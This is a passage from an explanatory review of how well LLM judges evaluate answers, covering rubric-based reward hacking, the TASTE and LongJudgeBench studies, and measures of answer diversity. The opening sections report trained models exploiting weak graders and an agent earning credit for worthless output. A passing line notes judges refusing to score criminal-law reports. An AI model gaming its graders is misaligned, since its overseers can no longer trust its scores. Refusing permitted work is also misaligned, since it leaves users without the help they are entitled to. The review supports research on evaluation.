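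In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, a 2026 paper from the data company Scale AI, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen 2.5 7B, on medical and science questions, each with its own rubric. GPT-4o mini graded the answers in one version of the experiment, and the more accurate GPT-OSS-120B graded them in another. A panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 checked the grades but did not influence the training.

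With the weaker grader, the training score kept rising while the panel's score leveled off. Every 25 steps, the researchers checked the criteria that the grader had newly marked as satisfied. Early in the medical training, all three panel members rejected 39% of these, and by the end they rejected 65%. In science, the share rose from 63% to 75%. The grader often accepted answers that met only one part of a two-part requirement, or gave credit for a claim that the answer only implied. HealthBench scores also peaked partway through training and then lost a quarter of their gain, so the harm extended beyond the training rubrics.

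The stronger grader made far fewer mistakes. The panel rejected 15% to 21% of its new credits in medicine, with no upward trend, and HealthBench scores rose until the end. But the medical answers still got worse in ways that the rubric didn't cover. When the panel compared answers from before and after training using the rubric, it preferred the trained model on 85.8% of questions. Without the rubric, the same three models preferred the *untrained* model on 78.4%. They also rated the answers from 1 to 7 on several qualities:

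| Quality | Change after training |
|---|---|
| Completeness | +1.07 |
| Factual correctness | −0.85 |
| Relevance | −1.10 |
| Conciseness | −2.91 |
| Overall quality | −1.02 |

The trained model wrote much longer answers, with more claims and more false claims. The rubrics probably contributed more to the extra length than the judges' own preferences did, since the same judges marked the long answers down without a rubric. About 90% of the rubrics' weight rewarded including something, and less than 9% was for being correct or leaving something out. Mahmoud and colleagues didn't test whether changing that balance would solve the problem. They also ran each version of the training only once, and their evidence that quality fell comes from other LLM judges, which may share some of the graders' faults.

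Training can also exploit a judge more crudely, as *Gaia2* (2026) found when an agent learned to get credit for worthless output.

A company that trained its own model on the nurses' rubric would therefore need a check that the training never used. It could have the nurses compare replies from before and after training without looking at the rubric. If they preferred the old replies even though the rubric score had risen, the company should stop training and find out what the rubric had left out.

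## Whether LLM judges can assess nuance in expert and very long answers

The faults a rubric misses are often matters of emphasis or originality, which experts find easier to recognize than to describe. For example, a researcher can see that a well-written plan would answer a question nobody needs answered, but an LLM judge may miss this. Very long answers are also hard to judge because the part that matters may be one page out of thirty.

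### Collecting researchers' preferences

*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether models can tell which of two proposals for AI safety research an experienced researcher would prefer. The team started with 93 proposals that people had pitched to a four-month research fellowship at Anthropic. Claude Opus 4.6 inferred questions that might have prompted them, such as why defenses that score well in tests still fail against new attacks. The team added some questions of its own, and the same model then wrote new proposals in reply. After several rounds of selection, 135 proposals remained, three for each of 45 questions, all under 300 words.

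Ten safety researchers with six months to four years of experience rated the proposals, with four assigned to each question. They first worked alone, giving each proposal an overall score from 1 (a typical idea from a language model) to 5 (an idea worthy of a full-time researcher). They also recorded their confidence as weak, medium or strong. Then they met in pairs, discussed their disagreements and revised their scores.

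Baig and colleagues compared each researcher's preferences with those of the two people who rated the same proposals but discussed them in the other pair. Guessing would produce about 50% agreement.

| Researcher's confidence | Agreement before discussion | Agreement after discussion |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | 56% | 46% |
| Medium | 49% | 42% |
| Strong | 59% | 68% |
| Any | 53% | 49% |

Agreement rose from 53% to 68% only with both the discussion and the confidence filter. Without the filter, agreement after discussion was 49%, no better than before. People may have learned from discussion mainly when to trust their own judgment. Cancelling out random errors doesn't explain the whole improvement, because averaging a confident researcher's first scores with their partner's gave only 57% agreement. However, the 68% comes from only about 60 comparisons.

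For the final test, the team kept pairs of proposals that one researcher had scored at least two points apart, with strong confidence after discussion. The two proposals could answer different questions. 166 pairs qualified, but one proposal appeared in 40 of them, so the team capped each proposal at ten appearances, which left 92 pairs.

Researchers from the other discussion pair agreed with these labels 77% of the time. That estimate is based on a separately drawn score for each proposal, so a strict rater may have scored one and a lenient rater the other, which adds some false disagreement. Baig and colleagues found 83% agreement on the 50 pairs where another researcher had scored both proposals.

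### How the models scored

Baig and colleagues gave 19 models the researchers' rubric and asked for the probability that a particular researcher had scored one proposal higher than the other. They averaged each model's answers over both orders of the proposals, and over prompts with and without the original questions. Here are some of the results:

| Judge | Released | Labels matched |
|---|---|---|
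| Fable 5 | June 2026 | 60% |
| Kimi K3 | July 2026 | 59% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | October 2025 | 56% |
| Claude Opus 5 | July 2026 | 51% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July 2026 | 48% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | February 2026 | 41% |
| Other researchers | | 77% |

With so few pairs, only Fable 5's score was distinguishable from chance, and only narrowly. Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol were among the leading models on other tests but not on this one, so general ability didn't seem to help much. When Sarah Wang reran the test in November 2026, two newer models scored near chance and GPT-6.2 Astra scored below it. Models seem to do better on LMCA, perhaps because it is easier to judge whether an objection works than whether an idea deserves months of effort.

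Small changes to the test changed the scores a lot. Opus 5 matched 62% of the labels when the team asked for its own opinion instead of a prediction about a particular researcher. Four proposals also appeared ten times each, so a model's view of those four had a large effect on its score. On the 52 pairs without them, Haiku 4.5's score fell to 40%. Fable 5 matched 62% of the labels on those pairs and the other researchers matched about 70%, a gap of 8 points instead of 17.

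### Where the models went wrong

Swapping the order of two proposals changed Qwen3.7-Max's stated probability by 25 percentage points on average, the largest shift of any model. A shift that size could easily turn a 60% preference for one proposal into a preference for the other. Some of the shift was random, because asking again in the same order changed the probability by 16 points. Fable 5's probabilities moved by only about 4 points, whether the order was swapped or kept the same. Models that were more sensitive to order tended to match fewer labels (a correlation of −0.46), even though their scores were averaged over both orders.

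The models also gave too much weight to how well each proposal answered the question. Under the rubric, researchers were to ignore this and judge the idea itself, since all the proposals answered well enough. The models were given the same instruction but often didn't follow it. When two proposals answered the same question, 42% of the models' explanations relied mainly on which one answered it better, compared with 5% when the questions were different.

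Only 18 of the 92 pairs shared a question. On those pairs, other researchers agreed with 82% of the labels, while 16 of the 19 models matched fewer than half when they could see the question. Fable 5 matched 31% with the question visible and 47% with it hidden. Hiding the question raised the accuracy of five leading models by 17 points on average. On pairs with different questions, Fable 5 did better with the questions visible (69%) than with them hidden (61%).

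Baig and colleagues also asked five models which proposal in each pair was more novel and which was more important, and compared the answers with the models' and researchers' preferences:

| Quality, as the models saw it | Correlation with the models' preferences | Correlation with the researchers' preferences |
|---|---|---|
| Importance | 0.56 to 0.83 | 0.07 to 0.23 |
| Novelty | −0.22 to 0.12 | 0.36 to 0.51 |

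The models could evidently recognize novelty but gave it almost no weight in their choices. Novelty seems to have mattered to the researchers, and a judge that always picked the more novel proposal might have matched more labels than Fable 5 did, although nobody could have known that before seeing the labels.

Showing the models earlier verdicts from the same researchers raised Kimi K3's score from 59% to 66% but lowered Opus 5's from 51% to 41%. In their explanations, models often used shortcuts such as checking which techniques a researcher had liked before. The rubric was more useful to Fable 5, which matched only 46% of the labels without it.

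### Ten minutes per proposal

One objection is that neither the researchers nor the models had enough time. The researchers had 90 minutes to rate 15 proposals, three for each of five questions, and another 60 to discuss them. That allowed six minutes of reading and four minutes of discussion per proposal. A researcher can hardly check in ten minutes whether someone has already tried an idea. The models answered from the text alone, without searching for earlier papers or discussing the proposals with another model.

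Fable 5, the best model, matched 48% of the labels at its lowest reasoning effort and 60% at its highest. More effort also helped when it scored one proposal at a time. No other model improved with effort in both formats.

People can also produce misleading results when they judge quickly. In a separate comparison of longer proposals, without discussion or confidence ratings, model-written proposals beat human-written ones about half the time. The researchers agreed with one another only about half the time, so their verdicts were probably mostly noise rather than evidence of equal quality. In December 2025 the team had entered two model-written proposals in a real selection round for the fellowship. One came 37th out of 74 and the other came last, and nobody noticed that a model had written them. Baig and colleagues think this partly shows how little a reviewer can tell in a short time.

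The objection does limit what the 77% means, because that figure comes from people who had discussed the proposals with a colleague. The test shows only that models did worse than researchers working in pairs. A more equal test would let two models discuss each proposal, or give both people and models an hour and a search engine. But lack of time can't fully explain the models' low scores, because the researchers reached 77% agreement in those ten minutes.

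### Judging very long documents

TASTE's proposals fit on a page, but Chen and colleagues built LongJudgeBench to test judges on long documents. It has 1,944 items with expert verdicts. The answers average about 9,250 tokens (the word fragments that models read and write), or roughly 7,000 English words. In seven earlier tests of LLM judges, the average answer had fewer than 450 tokens.

The benchmark combines six datasets. Some use pointwise scoring, and the researchers compare the scores to see which document the judge prefers. Others use pairwise comparison or ranking. Chen and colleagues tested seven models, one of them with its reasoning both on and off, which makes eight judges. Each judge worked with no aid, with a rubric, with a reference such as an expert's report, and with both. Averaged over the eight judges, the accuracy was:

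| What the judge assessed | No aid | Rubric | Reference | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Research reports in plain text | 55% | 71% | 63% | 70% |
| Research reports with tables, figures and layout | 42% | 48% | 42% | 47% |
| Structure of scientific surveys | 55% | 62% | 61% | 49% |
| Content of scientific surveys | 58% | 49% | 54% | 53% |
| Creative writing | 58% | 58% | – | – |
| Whether a long analysis reached the right answer | 55% | 55% | 82% | 78% |
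| Insight in medical reviews | 52% | 48% | 50% | 50% |

The best combination, Qwen3-Max with a reference, averaged 67% across the tasks that had references. Only 12 of the 32 combinations of judge and aid exceeded 60%. Qwen3-32B's average fell from 58% to 53% when its reasoning was turned on, though reasoning helped on formatted reports and creative writing. Stronger models now exist, so the percentages may be out of date, but the differences between tasks are still informative.

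The effect of a rubric on GPT-5.2's accuracy as a judge depended heavily on the task. A rubric raised its accuracy from 47% to 71% on plain-text research reports and from 42% to 72% on the structure of surveys, but lowered it from 33% to 20% on the content of surveys. Criteria for structure are probably easier to write and apply. A list is less able to capture whether a survey covers the important work, and a judge given a list may ignore anything that isn't on it.

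A reference helped most when it contained the answer, because the judges could seldom tell whether a long analysis had reached the right conclusion without the correct answer to compare it with. For medical insight, neither a rubric nor a reference improved the average. A reference can show what one expert concluded, but a different conclusion may be just as insightful.

### Looking thorough without answering the question

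Some of the judges' errors look like failures to assess nuance. One user asked how to simulate an external electric field acting on a catalyst when the orientation of the molecule is uncertain. The reply ran to about 12,000 tokens and covered the software's general instructions at length, but it spent only a few sentences on the orientation problem. Qwen3-Max scored it 9.26, and the human score was 5.87. The model apparently scored the reply highly for its thorough coverage, even though it barely answered the question.

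In another case, the user asked how Anthropic had implemented Streamable HTTP, a way for programs to exchange data. The reply instead described a different kind of streaming, used in Anthropic's interface for developers. Qwen3-Max did not detect the error and gave the reply 8.85, while people gave it 5.37. A judge could have caught the first mistake by reading carefully, but needed to know that the two technologies were different to catch this one.

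Length alone doesn't explain the low accuracy. Chen and colleagues sorted each dataset by length and tested four of the stronger judges. Accuracy generally fell as documents got longer for surveys, formatted reports and final-answer checks. In creative writing it didn't fall, and some judges did better on longer pieces. On plain-text reports, accuracy was highest for documents somewhat shorter than the median.

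### How ties change the meaning of chance

Chen and colleagues compare these results with a random baseline of 50%, but a judge with no insight would score well below that on some tasks. A verdict counts as correct only if it matches the expert's exactly, including ties. If an expert prefers one survey and the judge rates both equally, the judge gets no credit, while picking one at random would be right half the time.

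If experts prefer one document in every pair, a judge that rates 60% of the pairs as ties and guesses on the rest will match the experts on 20% of pairs. GPT-5.2's accuracy on survey content with a rubric was also 20%, so the low score doesn't prove that it rated the worse surveys higher. It may have rated many of the pairs as ties.

Failures to give a verdict also count as errors. Adding both a rubric and a reference to the documents made some prompts too long for the model, which may be one reason why doing so sometimes lowered accuracy. Other judges refused to score reports about criminal law. A company could avoid both problems by choosing a different model or shortening the prompt, but a judge that consistently prefers worse reports needs a different remedy, so the company should count ties, failures and preferences for the worse report separately.

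Conflicting verdicts can also hide a judge's strengths. On creative writing, DeepSeek-V4-Flash contradicted itself on 62% of pairs when the two pieces were swapped, and its accuracy was 58%. Kimi K2.6 contradicted itself on only 11% and was 56% accurate. Each contradictory pair counts as half right, because one of the two verdicts must match the expert's. If neither model declared ties, DeepSeek was right on about 72% of the pairs where its verdict stayed the same, and Kimi on only 57%. The company could keep DeepSeek's consistent verdicts and send the other pairs to people, who would then have to read most of the pairs.

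### Missing expertise or noisy labels

Earlier LLM judges also agreed only modestly with specialists. In *Limitations of the LLM-as-a-Judge Approach for Evaluating LLM Outputs in Expert Knowledge Tasks*, Szymanski, Ziems and colleagues (2024) found that the judges agreed with registered dietitians on 68% of comparisons and with clinical psychologists on 64%. As with TASTE, the judges may lack the experts' knowledge, or the experts' verdicts may contain so many errors that even an excellent judge couldn't match them.

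A rough calculation shows how much of Fable 5's shortfall on TASTE could come from noisy labels. It assumes that the researcher who gives a label and the researcher who checks it each pick the better proposal with probability q, and that their mistakes are independent. Their 77% agreement then implies that q is about 0.87, so a perfect judge would match 87% of the labels. A judge that matched 60% of them would be picking the better proposal about 64% of the time, so noise would account for only about four points of the shortfall.

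The results on individual pairs fit this estimate. Most of the other researchers agreed with the label on 63 pairs and disagreed with it on 16. On the 63 pairs, Fable 5 matched 64% of the labels and Kimi K3 matched 57%. On the 16 pairs, both matched 56%. If noise were the main problem, both models should have scored much higher on the pairs where most researchers agreed with the label.

But the calculation assumes that whatever researchers agree on is quality. One of the ten researchers supplied 38 of the 92 labels, and another supplied 27. All ten came from two AI safety organizations, so they may share tastes that other good researchers don't. A judge would lose points for departing from those tastes, even with good reason.

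The recorded discussions also suggest that careless reading caused only part of the disagreement. Using Fable 5, Baig and colleagues sorted 129 disagreements by their main cause:

| Main cause | Share of disagreements |
|---|---|
| Different expectations about how a technique or a future AI would behave | 23% |
| Different weights for importance, feasibility and novelty | 21% |
| One researcher misread the proposal | 17% |
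| One researcher didn't know about earlier work | 9% |
| Both found the text confusing | 6% |
| Unclear how far the proposal answered the question | 5% |
| Other | 19% |

In one discussion, two researchers disagreed about a plan to check whether attacks on a model's safeguards leave traces. One defended it as the simplest first step, while the other thought it lacked novelty. They understood each other's reasons, but neither changed their ranking. More time would help with misreadings and unfamiliar work, but it probably wouldn't resolve this kind of disagreement.

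In LongJudgeBench, the likely explanation for judges' low accuracy varies by task. Judges that weren't given the final answer to an analysis were right only 55% of the time, probably because they couldn't work it out reliably. Differences in taste can't explain this, since the answer is either right or wrong. On formatted research reports, noisy labels are a more plausible explanation. The expert annotation cost about $2,260 for 640 documents, or roughly $3.50 for a document of about 10,000 tokens. Reading one carefully takes perhaps half an hour, so some experts may have read quickly.

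TASTE also suggests a third explanation, that models know enough but apply a different standard. Random errors in the labels pull a judge's score toward 50% but can't push it consistently below. Most models scored below 50% on proposals for the same question, and hiding the question raised their scores. Models that reward the wrong quality would produce this pattern, though 18 pairs are too few to be sure.

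A few more experiments could separate these explanations. More researchers could judge the same pairs independently to show which labels are reliable. If noise is the cause, the models should score much higher on the reliable labels. The team could also let a model search the literature and read the papers a proposal builds on, which should help if it lacks knowledge. If a model improves only when the team hides the question or tells it to give more weight to novelty, it was probably judging by the wrong standard.

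Experimental results could replace opinions as the standard. *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) gave models eight fixed research problems and had them choose experiments, which a separate coding agent ran. The score depends on how much computing a model needs to match the best expert attempt. Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient as that attempt (95% interval 1.15 to 4.37). A leading model can therefore choose experiments very well when it sees the results as it goes. Choosing between two untested ideas is a different skill, and the original TASTE results did not include Opus 5.5.

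Later publications offer another, less direct standard. *IdeaTaste* (Zhong, Xu and colleagues, 2026) had six models write more than 90,000 proposals from the literature available in 2025, then compared them with what researchers in the same fields published in 2026. The models fell well short of the human research communities in both the ideas they proposed and the papers they cited. But this tests how well models write proposals rather than how well they judge them, and a good idea may not match anything published the following year.

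The most direct check would be to carry out all 50 proposals in the TASTE benchmark and see which produced useful results. The fellowship assigns two people to each project for four months, so this would take about 33 person-years.

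## Judging the diversity of answers

An LLM judge could match expert opinion on every single answer and still miss that a model tells everyone the same thing. Suppose ten people ask a chatbot for the opening of a story about a storm. Three of the replies begin like this:

> Marta had kept the lighthouse for thirty years when the sea brought her dead husband's letter.
>
> The bottle reached Elias's lighthouse at the height of the storm, with his late wife's handwriting inside.
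>
> On the last night before the lighthouse closed, Wren found her drowned father's message on the rocks.

Suppose a chatbot writes ten story openings, and all of them have a lighthouse, a storm and a message from the dead. A judge that sees them one at a time gives each 8 out of 10, and each may deserve it. Another chatbot's ten openings have four different plots and score 7 each. The first chatbot has the higher average, and it would also win pairwise comparisons, because each comparison shows the judge only one of its openings.

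Real models repeat themselves like this. *Echoes in AI* (2025) describes machine-written stories with rich plots whose elements recur in other stories from language models. Few benchmarks could detect this repetition. *NoveltyBench* (Zhang, Diddee and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 67 benchmark papers from two recent conferences and found that over 90% evaluated only a single or best answer from each model.

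### Three measures of difference

To measure diversity, researchers collect several answers to the same question and compare them. The easiest comparison is word overlap. The three openings above share few words apart from "lighthouse", so by this measure they would look quite diverse.

A second method uses a model to convert each text into an *embedding*, a long list of numbers. Texts with similar meanings get similar lists. Cosine similarity compares two lists and is 1 when they point in the same direction and around 0 when the texts have nothing in common. This method can detect paraphrases, but it combines plot, topic, style and length in one score.

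The third method groups answers that a reader would consider the same, then counts the groups. This comes closest to measuring what matters to readers, but someone has to decide which answers count as the same.

### NoveltyBench

Zhang and colleagues use the third method. They wrote 100 of the 1,100 prompts in their benchmark and took the rest from real conversations with ChatGPT. They treat two answers as different only if someone who has seen one would probably benefit from seeing the other, so a story retold with new character names counts as the same answer.

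The researchers labeled 1,100 pairs of answers by this rule and trained a small language model on 1,000 of them. The resulting classifier takes a chatbot's answers in order and compares each one with a randomly chosen member of each existing group. The answer joins the first group that matches, or starts a new one if none matches. The number of groups among *k* answers is called distinctₖ.

The paper gives the classifier's accuracy on the other 100 pairs as 79% in one place and 71% in another. Such errors shrink the difference in group counts between repetitive and varied sets of answers. If a classifier got a random 20% of comparisons wrong, ten copies of one answer would form about two groups on average, and ten entirely different answers would form only about 5.5, because each new answer could be wrongly matched to any existing group.

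A chatbot could get a high count by writing nonsense, so a second measure adds quality:

> utilityₖ = (1 − p) / (1 − pᵏ) × the sum of pⁱ⁻¹ × uᵢ over the answers that start a new group

Here *uᵢ* is the quality of answer number *i* on a scale from 1 to 10, and *p* is the user's patience, the chance that someone who has seen one answer asks for another. Zhang and colleagues set *p* to 0.8. Repeated answers add nothing to the score, and the fraction at the front scales the result so that a perfect set scores 10.

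For ten answers, the weights 1, 0.8, 0.64 and so on add up to 4.46. Only the first lighthouse opening counts, which gives 8 / 4.46, or 1.8. Suppose the second chatbot's four plots first appear in openings 1, 2, 4 and 7. Their weights add up to 2.57, so its utility is 7 × 2.57 / 4.46:

| Chatbot | Average score | Different plots | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 8 | 1 | 1.8 |
| Second | 7 | 4 | 4.0 |

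The ranking depends on the patience setting, *p*. If *p* were below about 0.14, hardly anyone would ask for a second opening, and the first chatbot would rank higher. The quality scores come from a model trained to predict which answers people prefer, so any bias it has toward length or style carries over into the utility.

Zhang and colleagues tested 20 models that were current in early 2025, sampling ten answers to each prompt. These are some of the results:

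| Model | Different answers out of 10 | Utility |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 1.76 | 2.36 |
| Gemini 2.0 Pro | 2.25 | 2.64 |
| GPT-4o | 2.88 | 3.27 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 5.66 | 4.63 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 6.74 | 2.81 |

Two very small models, Llama and Gemma, varied their answers most. Llama's variety was of little use, since its utility was lower than GPT-4o's, but Gemma had the highest utility of all 20 models.

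Eight of the researchers answered the 100 prompts they had written, and their answers were more varied than those of most models. Asked for the best car to get in 2023, they named eight different cars, although one was a 2025 model. All five GPT-4o answers printed in the paper recommended the Toyota RAV4 Hybrid.

When the researchers kept asking three leading models for a different answer, with the earlier answers still in view, the models' answers were roughly as varied as those of the eight people. But someone who asks once and gets a sensible answer has no reason to ask again.

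Jain, Lanchantin and colleagues (2025), in *Task-Dependent Evaluation of LLM Output Homogenization*, checked several measures against people's opinions. Eleven people decided whether the two answers in each of 105 pairs were meaningfully different. The table shows how each measure correlated with the majority verdict:

| Measure | Spearman correlation |
|---|---|
| NoveltyBench's classifier | 0.60 |
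| Word overlap | 0.63 |
| Embedding distance | 0.78 |
| LLM judges told which differences matter | 0.90 to 0.94 |

The LLM judges did much better than the trained classifier when the researchers told them what to look for in each type of task, such as plot or setting in a story and viewpoint in advice. The result is weaker for creative writing, where the judges' correlations ranged from 0.67 to 0.87 and people also agreed with one another least. The study used only 15 pairs for each type of task, and all the answers came from GPT-4o.

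### Infinity-Chat and the missing baseline

Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, examined how similar a model's answers are to each other and to other models' answers. Their dataset, Infinity-Chat, contains 26,070 open-ended queries from real chatbot conversations. They had more than 70 models answer 100 of these queries 50 times each and reported 25 of the models in detail. In 79% of cases, one model's answers to a query had an average embedding similarity above 0.8. Answers from two different models had an average similarity of 0.71 to 0.82, depending on the pair. Two of Alibaba's Qwen models produced the same motto for a self-help page: "Empower Your Journey: Unlock Success, Build Wealth, Transform Yourself."

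A similarity of 0.8 is hard to interpret without a baseline. Answers to unrelated queries score between 0.1 and 0.2, but any two sensible answers to the same query will be more alike than that. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, therefore measured the similarity of pairs of answers that responded to the same query with different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief. These pairs had a median similarity of 0.70 to 0.72, and 20% to 32% of them exceeded 0.8. In Jiang and colleagues' data, 61.2% of same-query pairs exceeded 0.8, even with a sampling method meant to increase variety. So the models seem to repeat ideas, but much of the similarity comes from answering the same question.

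Labeling the ideas directly gives a result that is easier to interpret. Schaeffer and colleagues collected 750 metaphors about time from 15 newer models and had Claude Fable 5 note what each compared time to. A river appeared in 80.5% of them. But people have compared time to a river since antiquity, and nobody has measured how many would do so today if asked. The researchers tried to collect human answers to three prompts but suspected that language models wrote most of the submissions. A study by Wenger and Kenett, cited in *Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots* (2026), provides better evidence of how models compare with people. On standard creativity tests, language models' answers resembled one another substantially more than people's did, even after the researchers controlled for the answers' structure.

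Whether a remedy appears to work can also depend on the measure. When Schaeffer and colleagues told the models to write as a poet known for startling imagery, one embedding measure of variety nearly tripled, from 43.7 to 120.2. The effective number of ideas rose only from 3.3 to 4.0, which could have been chance. The poet prompt changed the wording of the metaphors, but it may have added few new ideas.

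Infinity-Chat also includes 31,250 human ratings, with 25 people rating each item. Jiang and colleagues compared these ratings with scores from language models, reward models and four LLM judges. The scores followed the average human rating less closely when the answers were of similar quality or when the raters disagreed, as they often do about open-ended answers.

Part of that drop is arithmetic. Suppose a judge's score is an answer's true quality plus random error, and the score has a correlation of 0.8 with true quality. If the researchers keep only answers whose quality varies half as much, the correlation falls to about 0.55, even though the judge's errors are no larger. Disputed answers have a similar problem, because their average ratings tend to fall near the middle of the scale.

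The result still matters for diversity because the judge may consistently score one of five story openings higher when people like all five about equally. Training a model on the judge's scores then teaches it to write that opening every time. Jiang and colleagues point out that the judge's small preference can deprive users of four openings they would have liked just as much.

### Comparing ideas directly

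In *One Model, Many Modes* (2026), five LLM judges read 95 sets of ten answers and rated the diversity of each set as a whole, on a scale from 1 to 5. Their ratings agreed less for diversity (Krippendorff's alpha of 0.39) than for the quality (0.59) or novelty (0.65) of single answers.

People also find it difficult to rate numerically how similar two ideas are. In *IDEAlign* (Nam, Langlois and colleagues, 2026), experts did an easier task instead. They read three texts and picked the one whose idea differed most from the other two. Ten mathematics educators completed 640 of these tasks using comments on classroom discussions, and seven English teachers completed 458 using feedback on student essays.

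The researchers compared the experts' choices with those of 36 automatic methods. The measure was Hellinger distance, which is 0 when two sets of probabilities are identical and 1 when they don't overlap:

| Method | Mathematics comments | Essay feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Guessing all three equally | 0.650 | 0.493 |
| Word overlap (BLEU) | 0.650 | 0.449 |
| Embeddings (ada) | 0.650 | 0.482 |
| Topic model (BERTopic) | 0.619 | 0.495 |
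| LLM judge (GPT-4.1) | 0.541 | 0.374 |

Nam and colleagues reported that the LLM judge improved on the other methods by 11% for mathematics and 18% for essays. On the mathematics comments, embeddings did no better than guessing, partly because they are affected by style. When the researchers rewrote two casual comments more formally without changing the content, similarity scores from five embedding models rose by between 17% and 82%, while two LLM judges' scores changed by 5% or less.

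The LLM judges still fell well short of the experts. GPT-4.1 matched the majority choice on 70.6% of the mathematics tasks that experts found easy and 44.1% of the hard ones, where guessing would give about 33%. It is unclear how well another expert would have done, because the mathematics data seem to contain no disagreement, probably because only one expert did each task. Equal guessing scores exactly 0.650 on these data, which is its score when all the recorded choices for a task are the same. The researchers recommend using LLM judges to sort and flag texts before people review them, not to replace the people.

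A judge can also label the answers one at a time and leave the comparison to a program. In *Improving Diversity in LLM Short Story Generation* (Solati Dehkordi and Lampos, 2026), an LLM judge identified each story's genre, style, tone and named characters. A program then measured how evenly a group of stories was spread over the categories and how often the names recurred. Training on this measure increased diversity by more than 9% on average compared with other methods. Its weakness is that it ignores features the judge doesn't label, such as subject, so ten stories about lighthouses would still score high for genre if each were in a different one.

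### Experts and LLM judges on creative writing

Diverse answers are useful only if some of the unusual ones are good, so a judge of creative writing also has to recognize good unusual work. Chakrabarty, Laban and Wu (2025), in *AI-Slop to AI-Polish?*, assembled 4,729 judgments about which of two texts was better written, 2,770 from people with writing expertise and the rest from crowd workers. Without special training, leading models of the time, including GPT-4o and o1, scored no more than a few points above the 50% expected from guessing. They did worst when comparing a person's text with a model's. In one example, a model preferred its own paragraph to one by the Nobel laureate Annie Ernaux.

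A model that Chakrabarty and colleagues trained on professional writers' edits reached 74%. Language models can therefore learn much of what experts look for in writing. However, this one may partly have learned to recognize AI text, because each of its training pairs consisted of a machine-written paragraph and an expert's improved version of it.

Tutone, Franceschelli and Musolesi (2026), in *The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models*, used newer writers, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. People and an LLM judge rated 100 stories by models and 100 by people without knowing who had written them. These are the average creativity ratings out of 5:

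| Rater | Stories by people | Stories by models |
|---|---|---|
| People | 3.16 | 3.27 |
| LLM judge | 4.90 | 5.00 |

Tutone and colleagues used an open-source model as the judge. It gave every machine-written story full marks for creativity and originality, so an unusual story couldn't score higher than a familiar one. On the human-written stories, its ratings of surprise were unrelated to people's (Kendall's tau of 0.01). But the researchers tested only this one judge, and they don't describe their human raters as experts.

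Other studies are more favorable to LLM judges. Sawicki, Grześ and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Language Models Outperform Non-Experts in Poetry Evaluation?*, ranked 90 poems by where they had been published. Claude 3 Opus and GPT-4o could match that ranking better than non-experts did. In *Death of the Novel(ty)* (2025), the odds that expert writers preferred a passage were 1.88 times as high for each extra point of novelty an LLM judge gave it. The judge's scores for whether the writing made sense in context predicted the preferences of crowd workers but not those of the experts.

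Experts and average readers often want different things from a story. The studies listed in *The Reader is the Metric* (2025) include two in which literary experts preferred stories by professional writers to machine-written ones, and two in which average readers preferred the machine-written ones. A judge that agrees with average readers may therefore reward a smooth, familiar story that an expert would mark down.

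### When everyone should get the same answer

Answers should sometimes be the same, as when ten people ask for the dose of a medicine. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their benchmark doesn't show how much variety users want, and that consistency is crucial in areas such as healthcare and law.

Random variety can make advice worse even when several answers are good. Suppose a quiet talk is the right first step for 70% of the families who ask the driving question, and a doctor's warning is right for the other 30%. A chatbot that always recommends the talk is right for 70% of families. A chatbot that chooses at random, recommending the talk 70% of the time and the doctor's warning 30% of the time, is right for only 58% (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3).

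A better reply would describe both approaches and explain how to choose between them. Every family could then find the right advice, but if all the replies did this, NoveltyBench would count them as a single answer. A measure of diversity in advice should therefore also count the options within each reply. This matters less for fiction, where a reader usually wants one story and the harm is that everyone else gets the same one.

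Jain and colleagues allow for such differences by sorting questions into eight types and defining useful variety separately for each. If a question has one correct answer, variety earns no credit. Responses to a mathematics problem should all reach the same final answer, but their methods can vary. Advice can offer different viewpoints, and stories can differ in elements such as plot, tone or setting.

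They used the same definitions to prompt models for five answers to each question. When the prompt only asked for diverse answers, models gave about two different answers to questions that had one correct answer. With prompts written for each type of question, GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4 gave one answer to these questions and still gave more varied answers to open-ended ones. The method depends on identifying the question type correctly, which commercial models did about 85% of the time and open models only about half the time.

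One reply can also combine content that should stay the same with content that can vary. Every reply to a family in the same place should give the same rules on who may report an unsafe driver, but the suggested first step can differ. The company could have an LLM judge check the fixed parts one reply at a time, and have a nurse sort the suggested first steps from ten replies into groups. It could then change a detail in the question, such as by adding that the father has no regular doctor. If most replies still begin with a call to his doctor, the model is giving everyone the same answer when it shouldn't.

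## How much a small set of questions can show

If a model tells a family to call a doctor the father doesn't have, that one reply is enough to prove the model can make this mistake. But if the company also wants to know how often the model makes it, or whether a rival model makes it less often, the number of questions matters a great deal.

A single success can be just as informative. Wang (2025) points out in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* that nobody would object to a sample of one if a model solved an important open problem. But if success is that unlikely, most such tests end in failure and reveal very little.

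### The margin around a score

*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) treats the questions in a test as a random draw from a much larger population of questions. A model's test score is an estimate of its true success rate on that population. The *standard error* is the typical size of the error caused by the random choice of questions. For pass/fail results it is √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the score and n is the number of questions. A *95% confidence interval* runs from 1.96 standard errors below the score to 1.96 above it. If researchers repeated the test many times with new questions, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true rate.

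As a judge on TASTE, Fable 5 matched 60% of the labels on 92 pairs. The standard error is √(0.6 × 0.4/92), or 5.1 points, so the 95% confidence interval is 60% plus or minus 10 points. Halving that margin would take four times as many pairs.

This formula becomes unreliable with few questions. In *Position*, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) simulated tests of 100 questions and found that the formula's 95% intervals contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time. If a model passes all 20 questions in a test, the formula gives a margin of zero, as if the model could never fail. Bowyer and colleagues recommend Bayesian intervals or the Wilson interval, a standard alternative in common statistics software. When the nurse finds that 9 of a model's 30 answers ignored what the asker said, the Wilson interval for the rate of that fault runs from 17% to 48%.

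### When no answer fails

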